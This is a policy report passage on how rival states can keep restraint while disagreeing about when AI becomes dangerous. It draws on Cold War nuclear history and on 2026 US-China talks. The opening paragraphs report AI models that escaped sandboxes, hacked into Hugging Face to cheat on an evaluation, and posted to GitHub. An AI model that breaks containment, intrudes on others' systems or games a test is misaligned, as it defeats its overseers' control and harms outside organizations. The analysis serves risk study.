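In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models did this to cheat on an evaluation, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate case in which an unreleased model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that other leading laboratories had similar incidents.

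None of these incidents was a loss of control as this report defines it, because people could still stop the systems. In the simple calculation above, each would count as another safe step and raise the threshold estimate. That would repeat NASA's error with the O-rings, because the models left an environment that engineers had built to contain them, and optimizing for a better test score was enough to cause this.

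The Hugging Face incident also showed that a developer can misjudge its own model's capabilities. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer can make that mistake, both A and B should be less confident about what level A has reached, which raises their estimates of the risk.

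A more optimistic reading is that the main problem was a missing safeguard, which OpenAI could add. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the guardrails in the company's commercial products would have detected the attack as unsafe. OpenAI now requires monitoring in all reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which takes roughly 20 percent more computing power. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew another lesson, that companies can't solve AI safety in secret and that defenders everywhere need broad access to AI. A cautious state might see broad access to such models as part of the danger.

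### Whether an incident would bring rivals together

An incident can end a dispute about a particular system even while the two states' estimates move further apart. Suppose A's system at level 78 breaks out of a test and attacks an outside company before A's engineers stop it. Both states think this was five times as likely to happen if the danger threshold lies below 78 than if it lies above. A's estimated risk rises from 1.4 to 6.6 percent, and B's from 34.5 to about 72 percent, so the gap between them grows from 33 to 66 points. But A's estimate is now above its 5 percent tolerance, so A stops the system, as B wanted.

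The dispute continues if A blames the escape on a monitor that somebody forgot to switch on. If A thinks a low threshold would make the incident only twice as likely, its estimate rises to 2.8 percent and it carries on. A would stop only if it thought a low threshold would make the incident at least 3.7 times as likely.

The incidents of July 2026 did not visibly bring Washington and Beijing together. They had been public for almost two months when Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. In the same week, Chen listed OpenAI's and Anthropic's hacking models among the threats to China, but as tools in foreign hands rather than systems that might escape. *Qiushi*'s warning in November expressed more alarm about AI itself, though whether the incidents influenced it is unclear.

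Tan argues that such warning shots will not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything and each state would expect its rival to deploy. Tan distinguishes this from the RAND model, which describes states deciding whether to start a race rather than states already in one.

Roussel and colleagues expect frightening incidents to have more effect. They say the growing number of cases of unpredictable behavior is one reason loss of control is coming to seem more damaging.

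OpenAI's response in 2026 gives each side some support. Constantin reports that the company paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* treated the Hugging Face incident and Astra's test results together as signs of growing risk. By September 1, however, the company was describing the safeguards it would use when it released Astra. The incident had slowed OpenAI and made development more expensive, but the company was still competing.

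Tan's argument is weaker when the rival is the more frightened state. After the breakout at level 78, B thinks a system that capable has probably passed the danger threshold, so B is less likely to build one. If A believed this, it would have less reason to hurry, and its own fear of ruin would count for more in its decision. But A may still suspect B's fear is a pretext.

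## Comparing the Cold War dispute over limited nuclear war

For almost three decades, the United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute somewhat like the one between State A and State B. Both feared a general nuclear war, in which each side would fire most of its weapons. But American officials kept planning for a war limited to a few nuclear weapons, while the Soviet government said publicly that any nuclear war would become general.

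### The American search for smaller strikes

Early American nuclear doctrine focused on preventing war, as Lin explains in *Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?* (1983), a summary of a paper by the Australian strategist Desmond Ball. If prevention failed, the United States planned to launch all available forces. The war plan SIOP-62 had 16 options, but the choice among them depended on how many hours of warning the United States had, according to Burr and Savranskaya's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009).

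Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's secretary of defense, wanted more options for fighting a nuclear war. In June 1962 he proposed attacking military targets and sparing Soviet cities, to give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American cities. The next nuclear war plan, SIOP-63, allowed up to 4,000 courses of action. McNamara later put more weight on being able to destroy Soviet society in response to any attack, the American half of mutual assured destruction.

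President Richard Nixon returned to the idea in January 1974 with National Security Decision Memorandum 242 (NSDM-242). He directed planners to prepare limited nuclear options, meaning strikes with few weapons on selected targets. These strikes were intended to end a war early, at the lowest possible level of fighting. Planners would hold back attacks on some things Soviet leaders valued, so that those leaders still had something to lose.

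In July 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which called for forces and command systems that could keep working through a long nuclear war. The directive also put more emphasis on Soviet military and leadership targets. Defense Secretary Harold Brown doubted that a small nuclear exchange would stay small, but he defended the directive's options as a way to convince Soviet leaders that they could not win at any level of conflict.

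The Reagan administration went further. An open letter to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger in The New York Review of Books cited a report that the administration's plans allowed for a nuclear war lasting up to six months.

### Ball's case against control

In 1980 the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London warned that leaders were unlikely to receive enough information to control a limited nuclear war, as Mather reported in *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*. The following year the institute published Ball's paper "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?", which became the best-known statement of this objection.

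Ball argued that to stop a limited nuclear war, leaders would have to know what the enemy had hit, keep control of their own forces and be able to talk to the other side. All of this depended on radars, satellite ground stations, command posts and communication lines, which are much easier to destroy than the weapons they serve. Ball estimated that the Soviet Union would need thousands of warheads to attack American nuclear forces, and that hundreds of American warheads would still survive. But 50 to 100 Soviet warheads could destroy the fixed command centers or cut their links to the forces. Even without such an attack, the electromagnetic pulse from a few high-altitude explosions could disable equipment across a continent.

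A limited strike might also look like a general one to the people under attack. In 1979 a congressional research office estimated that a Soviet attack limited to American missile silos, bomber bases and submarine bases could kill between 2 and 20 million people.

Ball conceded that much would depend on whether either side chose to attack command centers, and a government that wanted to negotiate would have reason to spare them. But PD-59 listed Soviet leaders among its targets, so an American president who followed it might kill the only people able to agree to a ceasefire.

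Other critics worried about how the idea of limited nuclear war would affect leaders before a war. A 1983 Princeton lecture, printed in The New York Review of Books, called the temptation to use nuclear weapons the chief danger, and believing that a war could be limited would strengthen that temptation. Kampmark (2016), in *The man who sank the myth of controlled nuclear warfare*, credits Ball with discrediting the idea that a nuclear war could be controlled. But American planners kept their limited options. Cimbala (2012), in *On Nuclear War*, observes that the Cold War ended before anyone had settled how to end a nuclear war.

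### What Soviet officers were planning

Soviet officials threatened to respond with full force to even a single American nuclear weapon. After the Cold War, John Hines, a former US Army officer and government analyst, asked retired Soviet officers and officials what they had actually planned. He found that the public threat was mainly meant to strengthen deterrence, and that Soviet leaders would have met to decide how to respond to a small American strike (Hines 1995, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*). Vitalii Kataev, who spent 18 years in the Communist Party's defense department, admitted that he didn't know how the leaders would have responded to an attack with 7 to 20 tactical weapons.

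The General Staff, which planned Soviet military operations, had secretly studied smaller responses. From 1976 it gradually added a phase of limited nuclear strikes, between the conventional fighting and the full nuclear exchange, to its picture of a future war. General Andrian Danilevich, an adviser to the chief of the General Staff, described debates about whether to answer 20 American strikes with 15, 20 or 30. In one set of targets, six missiles would go to Europe and two to the continental United States, so that Americans could not expect a limited war to spare their territory.

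These studies did not amount to a policy of limited war. Senior officers of the missile forces told Hines that they had never planned selective strikes, and Kataev insisted that the Party and military leadership never accepted them. East German archives show that some Warsaw Pact exercises included selective strikes, but the officers closest to the planning had no idea whether they could carry out such strikes or how the war would end. Soviet officials had publicly overstated how certain a massive response was, but their doubts about control were genuine.

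Soviet leaders also feared the weapons they were threatening to use. In a 1972 exercise, staff told General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens, and asked him to press a button to retaliate. Danilevich remembered him trembling and repeatedly asking the defense minister whether "this is definitely an exercise". Danilevich said that no political leader took part in a nuclear exercise for the next 18 years.

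In the 1960s Soviet crews needed hours to fuel their missiles and attach the warheads. By the mid-1970s they could launch in about a minute, and the preferred plan was to fire while American missiles were still in the air. This made striking first less necessary, but leaders would have had only minutes to tell a limited attack of 20 missiles from one of 1,000.

The interviews have weaknesses as evidence. Burr and Savranskaya point to fading memories and selective recall, and former officials of a defeated state had reason to present it as peaceful. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who commissioned the study, was not entirely persuaded by its claim that the defense industry decided how many weapons the Soviet Union built. The testimony about limited strikes is more convincing because it contradicts the old official line and the witnesses admitted what they didn't know.

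### The Proud Prophet war game

In June 1983 several hundred American officers and officials played a secret war game called Proud Prophet. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, by Frank Jones of the US Army War College, reconstructs it. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested the game and led its umpires. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made the main American decisions through stand-ins to hide their involvement from the other players.

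The simulated war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, followed by an invasion of West Germany. When Soviet forces began breaking through, Weinberger ordered the use of small nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviet team responded in kind. The front stabilized, but both sides moved on to larger weapons, and then to strategic strikes on military targets that also hit cities. Both sides could explain their actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Weinberger then ordered a general attack, and the simulated war killed half a billion people.

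This account relies mostly on the political scientist Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game; Phillip Karber, who helped create it and gave an interview in 2022; and an article by the journalist William Langewiesche. The Pentagon has released the official report, but with much of it deleted, including the findings. Retellings have also made the result more sweeping. A passage quoted in *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* describes many simulated scenarios that all ended in total war, whereas War Room describes a single game.

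One game can't show how likely escalation is. Lawyers, Guns & Money discusses a later study that simulated a war between the United States and China 15 times, with 3 runs ending in general nuclear war. At the same odds, Proud Prophet's single run would still have had a one-in-five chance of ending that way.

Americans also played the Soviet side, using Soviet plans as American experts understood them, so the massive Soviet reply shows only that some American experts expected one. War Room takes it as a sign that the American players had misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but Danilevich's account suggests that the real General Staff might have recommended a smaller reply. Bracken reports that Weinberger and Vessey discarded the idea of using nuclear weapons early after the game, which is better evidence of the game's effect. It seems to have moved two optimistic officials closer to Ball's view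 without giving them any new information about Soviet intentions.

### Recklessness, bluff and the risk of war

Most American officials thought Soviet leaders wanted to avoid a nuclear war, but a vocal minority, including Team B, took Soviet bomb shelters and training for nuclear combat as proof that Moscow expected to win one. Hines thinks Soviet leaders built the shelters because they doubted they could prevent an American attack. Other American analysts suspected that Moscow's public threat of massive response was a bluff and that it was secretly preparing selective strikes. They were partly right about the preparations.

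Soviet officers made a similar mistake about American missiles. In the mid-1960s they tested their own silos and found that a nuclear explosion on the ground up to a kilometer away would probably disable the missile inside. Satellite photographs then showed American silos close together under fairly thin covers. The officers assumed that American scientists had run the same tests, and concluded that the United States intended to fire its missiles first rather than wait for an attack. Soviet documents described them as first-strike weapons for the next two decades.

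Better analysis did not always help. In the early 1980s Hines stressed how well Soviet commanders had prepared to fight without nuclear weapons, to counter the belief that they would use them casually. Some American officials took this to mean that Moscow was planning to start a conventional war, which Hines did not believe.

These misreadings were most dangerous in a crisis. Burr and Savranskaya note that each side feared the other's strategy and thought it needed the option of striking first if it saw preparations for an attack. History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare* cites a speech by the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, saying that detecting such preparations was the agency's main objective from 1981. In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer. In the scenario, published by the National Security Archive, a limited nuclear attack fails to stop the enemy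 and commanders escalate. Jones, Blanton and Harper's *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* cites a secret American review that found relations were on a "hair trigger" that year.

Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Some compare Able Archer to the Cuban missile crisis, while others see the alarm largely as part of a propaganda campaign against new American missiles in Europe. Hines found that the American misjudgments had little effect on the arms race but could have misled leaders in an extreme crisis. The misreadings therefore probably made war somewhat more likely during a crisis, though nothing in the record shows that they made either government want war.

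### Threats that leave something to chance

Uncertainty about control could also prevent a war. Schelling (1980) devotes a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, to "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can't credibly threaten to destroy itself over a limited stake, but it can credibly threaten to do something that might lead to disaster. Suppose a general war would do each side 1,000 units of harm and a government wants to protect an ally worth 50. Nobody would believe a threat to start the war on purpose, but the government might well accept a 3 percent risk of it, since the expected harm is only 30. An attacker hoping to gain 10 would face the same expected harm and so have reason to stop.

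*Explaining Limited Conflicts* reports the criticism that theories of this kind never specified how a conflict might escalate out of control. Ball's paper describes one way this could happen, which is that a leader who has lost contact with the missile crews can't call off their attack.

James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense when Nixon signed NSDM-242, thought that Soviet disbelief that a nuclear war could stay limited would strengthen the American threat. Suppose Soviet leaders put the chance of escalation at 90 percent and American leaders put it at 3 percent. The Soviets would expect a limited American strike to bring them a loss of 900 units, so even a 2 percent chance of one would outweigh a gain of 10. The Americans would be willing to strike because they thought the risk was low. The disagreement would therefore help deterrence, but if deterrence failed, an overconfident president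 might fire a few nuclear weapons at a government that planned to respond with its whole arsenal.

If the roles had been reversed, the disagreement would have weakened deterrence. A defender who saw a 90 percent chance of escalation would not risk losing 900 to save 50, and an attacker who thought a nuclear war would stay small would have little to fear from attacking.

State B can't use the danger of A's own AI system in this way, because A considers that danger small. But B could use the risk that sabotage would start a war, which A can judge because it depends partly on how A would retaliate. Suppose such a war would be as bad as the catastrophe. B would still sabotage A's system at level 78 if the chance of war were below about 6 percent. A chance of just over 1.4 percent would be enough to deter A if A were sure that B would act. Between those figures, B's threat is credible and strong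 enough to deter A, even though the two states still disagree about AI.

The threat also fails if A suspects a pretext, because B could then deter A only by running a far higher risk of war than it would accept.

### How far the comparison holds

The two disputes have important similarities. Nobody could find out whether a nuclear war would stay limited without fighting one, just as a full test of the AI danger threshold might be a catastrophe. Official statements were also a poor guide to secret planning. The superpowers never resolved their disagreement, yet neither used a nuclear weapon against the other.

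However, Washington and Moscow knew which act they were arguing about. A nuclear explosion in war is unmistakable, and neither government considered the first one safe. A and B, by contrast, disagree about which AI systems are dangerous, and B may not know when A has started running a system above level 76.6.

This difference makes the disagreement matter sooner in the AI case. Suppose both superpowers saw a 1 percent chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in a given year. If one put the chance of escalation after that at 20 percent and the other at 90 percent, their estimates of the yearly risk of general war would be 0.2 and 0.9 percent. They could tolerate that disagreement as long as nobody fired. With A's system already running at level 78, the two states put the risk at 1.4 and 34.5 percent, and neither figure depends on a later decision to cross a line. A also earns its gain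 of 5 by running the system, while the superpowers gave up little in peacetime by not using their weapons.

The threat of retaliation restrained even an American president who believed nuclear war could stay limited, because thousands of Soviet weapons would survive an American strike and the Soviet government had promised to use them. Soviet leaders could also make escalation more likely by preparing for it, so American estimates of that risk had to take Soviet beliefs into account. With AI, state B can't make state A's system more dangerous by fearing it. B can threaten sabotage, but that is a much less certain punishment than nuclear retaliation.

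A closer nuclear parallel to the AI dispute would be a disagreement over whether bomb tests could ignite the atmosphere, with one government testing regularly and the other convinced that the next test might kill everyone. No such disagreement arose during the Cold War. The Cold War does show that rivals can disagree for decades about whether they could contain a disaster and still avoid the act that might start it, if both recognize the act and expect retaliation. But it is a single case, and the two sides may have been lucky.

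## Choosing measures that preserve restraint despite disagreement

The superpowers never settled their dispute over limited nuclear war, and State A and State B may not have to settle theirs to avoid an attack. B attacks A's system at level 78 because B puts the risk of catastrophe at 34.5 percent and gains from sabotage whenever that risk exceeds 25 percent. If A added safeguards that raised B's estimate of the danger threshold by 1.4 points, B would no longer attack the system, though it would still object to it. To end B's objections, the safeguards would have to raise that estimate by 6.2 points.

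Joint tests and incident reports can change states' estimates of the danger threshold, and inspection can show how capable a project is. If the states still disagree about the threshold, they can offer assurances or compensation, or protect themselves against harm.

### Joint tests and incident reports

In a joint test, scientists from both countries agree on what each result would mean, then examine the same model. They might check whether it tries to evade monitoring when it has the chance. The developer has to delay the model's release and show a competitor some of what it can do. Two states that start from different beliefs may still disagree after seeing the result. The test may change nothing if they also doubt each other's sincerity, for example if B suspects that A supplied a weaker model or A suspects that B's scientists would call any result alarming.

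Incident reports require less of a developer, which only has to describe what went wrong, although this can expose weaknesses in its security. They help only if the rival believes the absence of a report means there was no incident. Suppose B thinks a system at level 78 has a 60 percent chance of causing a reportable incident within a year if it has passed the danger threshold, and a 20 percent chance if it hasn't. If B trusts A to report every incident, a year without reports lowers B's estimate of the risk from 34.5 to 21 percent, and B no longer attacks. If B thinks A would hide half its incidents, the estimate falls only to 29 percent, and B still attacks.

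### Inspection

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Inspectors can check a nuclear power plant without learning much about a country's conventional forces. But companies and armies can use the same AI, so inspectors who saw enough to check how a state was using it might also learn commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe therefore place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control.

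This objection is weaker if B only wants to know how capable A's project is. Inspectors could run agreed tests on a model without seeing its code or training data. That might end a dispute caused by secrecy alone, such as the one over a project that B wrongly feared was well above level 70. But B would also want to know that A had no second project. Patell and Guest note that ruling out secret projects might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country. If A thinks the inspectors are spies, it will refuse inspections, and B may take the refusal as a sign of concealment.

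Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, for instance by requiring separate hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to keep access to valuable markets. The members would not need to agree about the danger threshold. But the arrangement would do little for a state that fears loss of control, because a civilian system could also escape control.

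### Reassuring a rival that fears domination

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* proposes assurances that address the fear of domination, not the fear of losing control. But the two fears can add up, so relieving one may be enough to prevent an attack. Suppose that B considers domination as bad as a catastrophe, and that sabotage works equally well against both. The table shows how B's fear of domination changes the level at which it attacks.

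| B's estimate of the chance that A would use a working system to dominate it | Level above which B attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 76.6 |
| 10 percent | 75.2 |
| 20 percent | 72.3 |
| 25 percent or more | Any level |

Reassurance could therefore prevent an attack at level 74 but not at level 78, where B's fear of losing control is enough on its own to make it attack.

Patell and Guest look for assurances that an aggressive state would be unwilling to give. Spending money up front to show goodwill does not provide one, because a state that planned to dominate its rivals would also be willing to spend it. A penalty for breaking the promise works better, but only if it exceeds the gain from domination. If domination were worth 60 units to state A, a 10-unit loss from damage to its reputation would not deter it.

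They suggest that the United States could begin by combining several measures:

- regular diplomacy, including unofficial talks
- writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI models should behave
- appointing officials with a record of restraint
- giving Congress more oversight of first strikes, covert action and secret weapons programs

These measures require fairly few resources, but some could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might convince a rival that such weapons were close.

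The paper's more speculative measures would require the United States to give up some control over its own assets. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country where it has little power and use them remotely, so that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. It could also build weapons that work only in response to an attack, or a mechanism that shuts down its military data centers if it strikes first. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a comparable mechanism, under which a complaint would bring back United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

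A state powerful enough to dominate the world might take its chips back. Patell and Guest accept that it is very difficult to reassure a rival that is certain the United States will gain such power and use it. They reply that real governments are less certain, and that a rival that expects to catch up needs an assurance only until it does. Some critics call restraint a concession to adversaries, but Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit by avoiding a war.

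James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, argues that AGI is unlikely to enable either a reliable disarming strike or a perfect defense against a well-prepared nuclear power. A nuclear-armed state that accepted this would have less reason to fear domination, even without promises from its rivals, but it would still fear losing control of AI.

Guaranteeing that future American models will also respect sovereignty could make a loss of control more likely. Engineers might have to build systems that pass this commitment on to their successors. Patell and Guest warn that this could limit engineers' ability to change a system's goals, which they may need to do to prevent accidents. B might then trust A's intentions more but also worry more that A will lose control of its system.

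### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

In the same collection, RAND's Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AI projects. A state can protect its projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival that an attack is unnecessary.

States can protect their facilities by hiding and hardening them, and by spreading work across many sites so that no single attack is decisive. They can also strike a rival's offensive forces first, but this risks starting the war it is meant to prevent. Most protection is expensive and may slow AI development, and a rival can still look for remaining weak points. Mueller answers that the American AI industry is already large and varied enough to be hard to attack effectively, and that teams playing the attacker could find its worst weaknesses.

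Retaliation may cost less to prepare, because the United States and China already have powerful armed forces. B gains only 5.7 units from sabotage at level 78, so a one-in-five chance of losing 30 units to retaliation would deter it. But B may expect to attack without being identified, or doubt that A would respond to a minor attack. Mueller points out that an attack small enough to hide may also achieve less. He recommends better ways to trace attacks, which would strengthen deterrence without threatening anyone.

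Mueller suggests reassuring a rival through greater transparency, technology exchanges between companies, and rewards that continue only while the rival behaves well. Suspicious governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so a state that has been racing hard can't change its reputation quickly. Mueller accepts this, but argues that the present hostility between Washington and Beijing may not last and that rivals can cooperate while they compete. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military value of AGI when its rival feels insecure.

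The three approaches can conflict. A state that protects its data centers can no longer reassure a rival by leaving them vulnerable, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. All three also aim to keep the project safe from attack, and they would protect a system that was about to escape its operators just as well as a harmless one.

In the example, compensation works only if B, the frightened state, pays A to stop. A would pay B at most 2.2 units not to attack, because A values the system at 3.6 and expects to keep it 40 percent of the time even if B attacks. B would want at least 5.7. If B pays, however, A might pretend to be reckless to collect the payment.

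### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, avoid falling far behind, and make its AI industry and wider society more resilient. Mazarr calls this combination "Resilient Equilibrium" and treats resilience as its central part.

Because Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, the proposal addresses a growing series of smaller dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make pathogens or models causing harm on their own, more than a sudden grab for power. Mutual attacks on AI projects would not remedy these smaller dangers. Mazarr also argues that each side's ability to retaliate after an attack kept the peace during the Cold War, whereas MAIM reverses this by depending on a constant threat to attack first.

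A mutual promise not to attack AI projects would restrict B more than A. B stops its own projects at level 71.8, which A considers safe, so A gives up little by promising not to attack them, while B gives up the chance to sabotage the system it fears most. B would be most tempted to break its promise just when A was relying on it, and A would have reason to doubt the promise from the start. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, but sees them as a basis for further measures.

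Resilience could make B's promise easier to keep. If B's preparations cut the harm it would suffer in a catastrophe from 100 to 72, sabotage at level 78 would no longer be worthwhile. Better cybersecurity and backup power might achieve this against a limited escape, but would do little against a superintelligence able to kill everyone. Resilience could also lead states to take more risk. If A's potential losses fell by the same amount, A could accept a risk of 6.9 percent instead of 5 percent for the same gain, and its stopping line would rise from 83.6 to 85.2.

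### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy for the United States also centers on resilience. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and remaining able to respond. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter the new weapons that AI might give its rivals. Frelinger and Mueller aim to avoid disaster and keep leaders' options open whatever course AI takes, not to win the race or slow it down.

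From B's point of view, A's precautions against sabotage could prevent a war by making the danger harder to stop. Suppose they meant that sabotage would remove only 40 percent of the risk instead of 60. B would no longer attack at level 78, but its expected loss would rise from 28.8 to 34.5, because sabotage would no longer reduce the risk enough to justify an attack. If B thought A was insincere, it might also see the fortified data centers as preparation for domination.

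Despite this objection, Rideout is still useful because it is meant to deter conflict, and a war between nuclear powers could be as bad as the catastrophe B fears. B could also adopt Rideout. If B could withstand A's new weapons, it would have less reason to fear domination or to rush its own projects. But protecting data centers doesn't help a country withstand an AI system's escape. Rideout can work without agreement about the danger threshold, but for that reason it doesn't remove the cautious state's main fear.

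### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. They discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the incident channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, with no permanent technical staff.

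On November 10, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This falls short of joint testing, since each country could still test its own models in private. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that a week later the governments had not publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

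The United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The leaders still agreed on undefined guardrails and on keeping humans involved in major military operations. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said competition would not affect the military agreement.

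Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, preferred to judge the dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI development, and they came with no means of verification or enforcement. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did during the Cold War.

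A channel for reporting AI incidents could help preserve restraint even if states A and B never agreed on the danger threshold. After an attack of unknown origin, A might suspect B while B suspected A's AI system. An early call could keep either state from retaliating against the wrong culprit, provided the state receiving the call believed it. But if the rules require reports only of "serious" incidents, A may not report a breakout that it considers harmless but B considers a warning of catastrophe. Requiring reports of specific visible events, such as a model leaving its test environment or entering another organization's computers, would avoid that problem.

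Yang objects that the Cold War hotline is the wrong model for most AI risk and wants an early-warning system instead, like those for disease outbreaks. A few governments control nuclear weapons through chains of command, whereas AI models spread among companies and users in many countries. The two ideas are compatible, since a warning system could detect an incident and the hotline could help leaders respond.

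### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, the UK Prime Minister's Office published a call by Prime Minister Andy Burnham for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

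States could accept most of this without agreeing about the danger threshold, as the table shows.

| Measure | What the states must agree on | Can it work if their threshold estimates differ? |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | Which events to report | Yes, if they list visible events |
| Exchange of testing methods | Which tests are useful | Yes, though they may read the results differently |
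| Human involvement in major military operations | Which operations count, and what involvement means | Yes |
| "Minimum guardrails" | The leaders have not defined them | Probably not, if they include a limit based on where danger starts |
| Manchester Compact | Standards for oversight, disclosure and checks | Mostly |
| A limit chosen for convenience | An easily observed line, such as the size of a data center | Yes, since neither has to think that danger starts there |

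If the Compact limited self-improving AI, it could run into the disagreement over the danger threshold. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but states that consider self-improvement manageable would have little reason to accept limits. A general agreement on human control would avoid the dispute, but A could sign it and keep running its system at level 78, because A believes its operators are in control.

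American opposition may be a more immediate obstacle. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, before Britain's G20 presidency.
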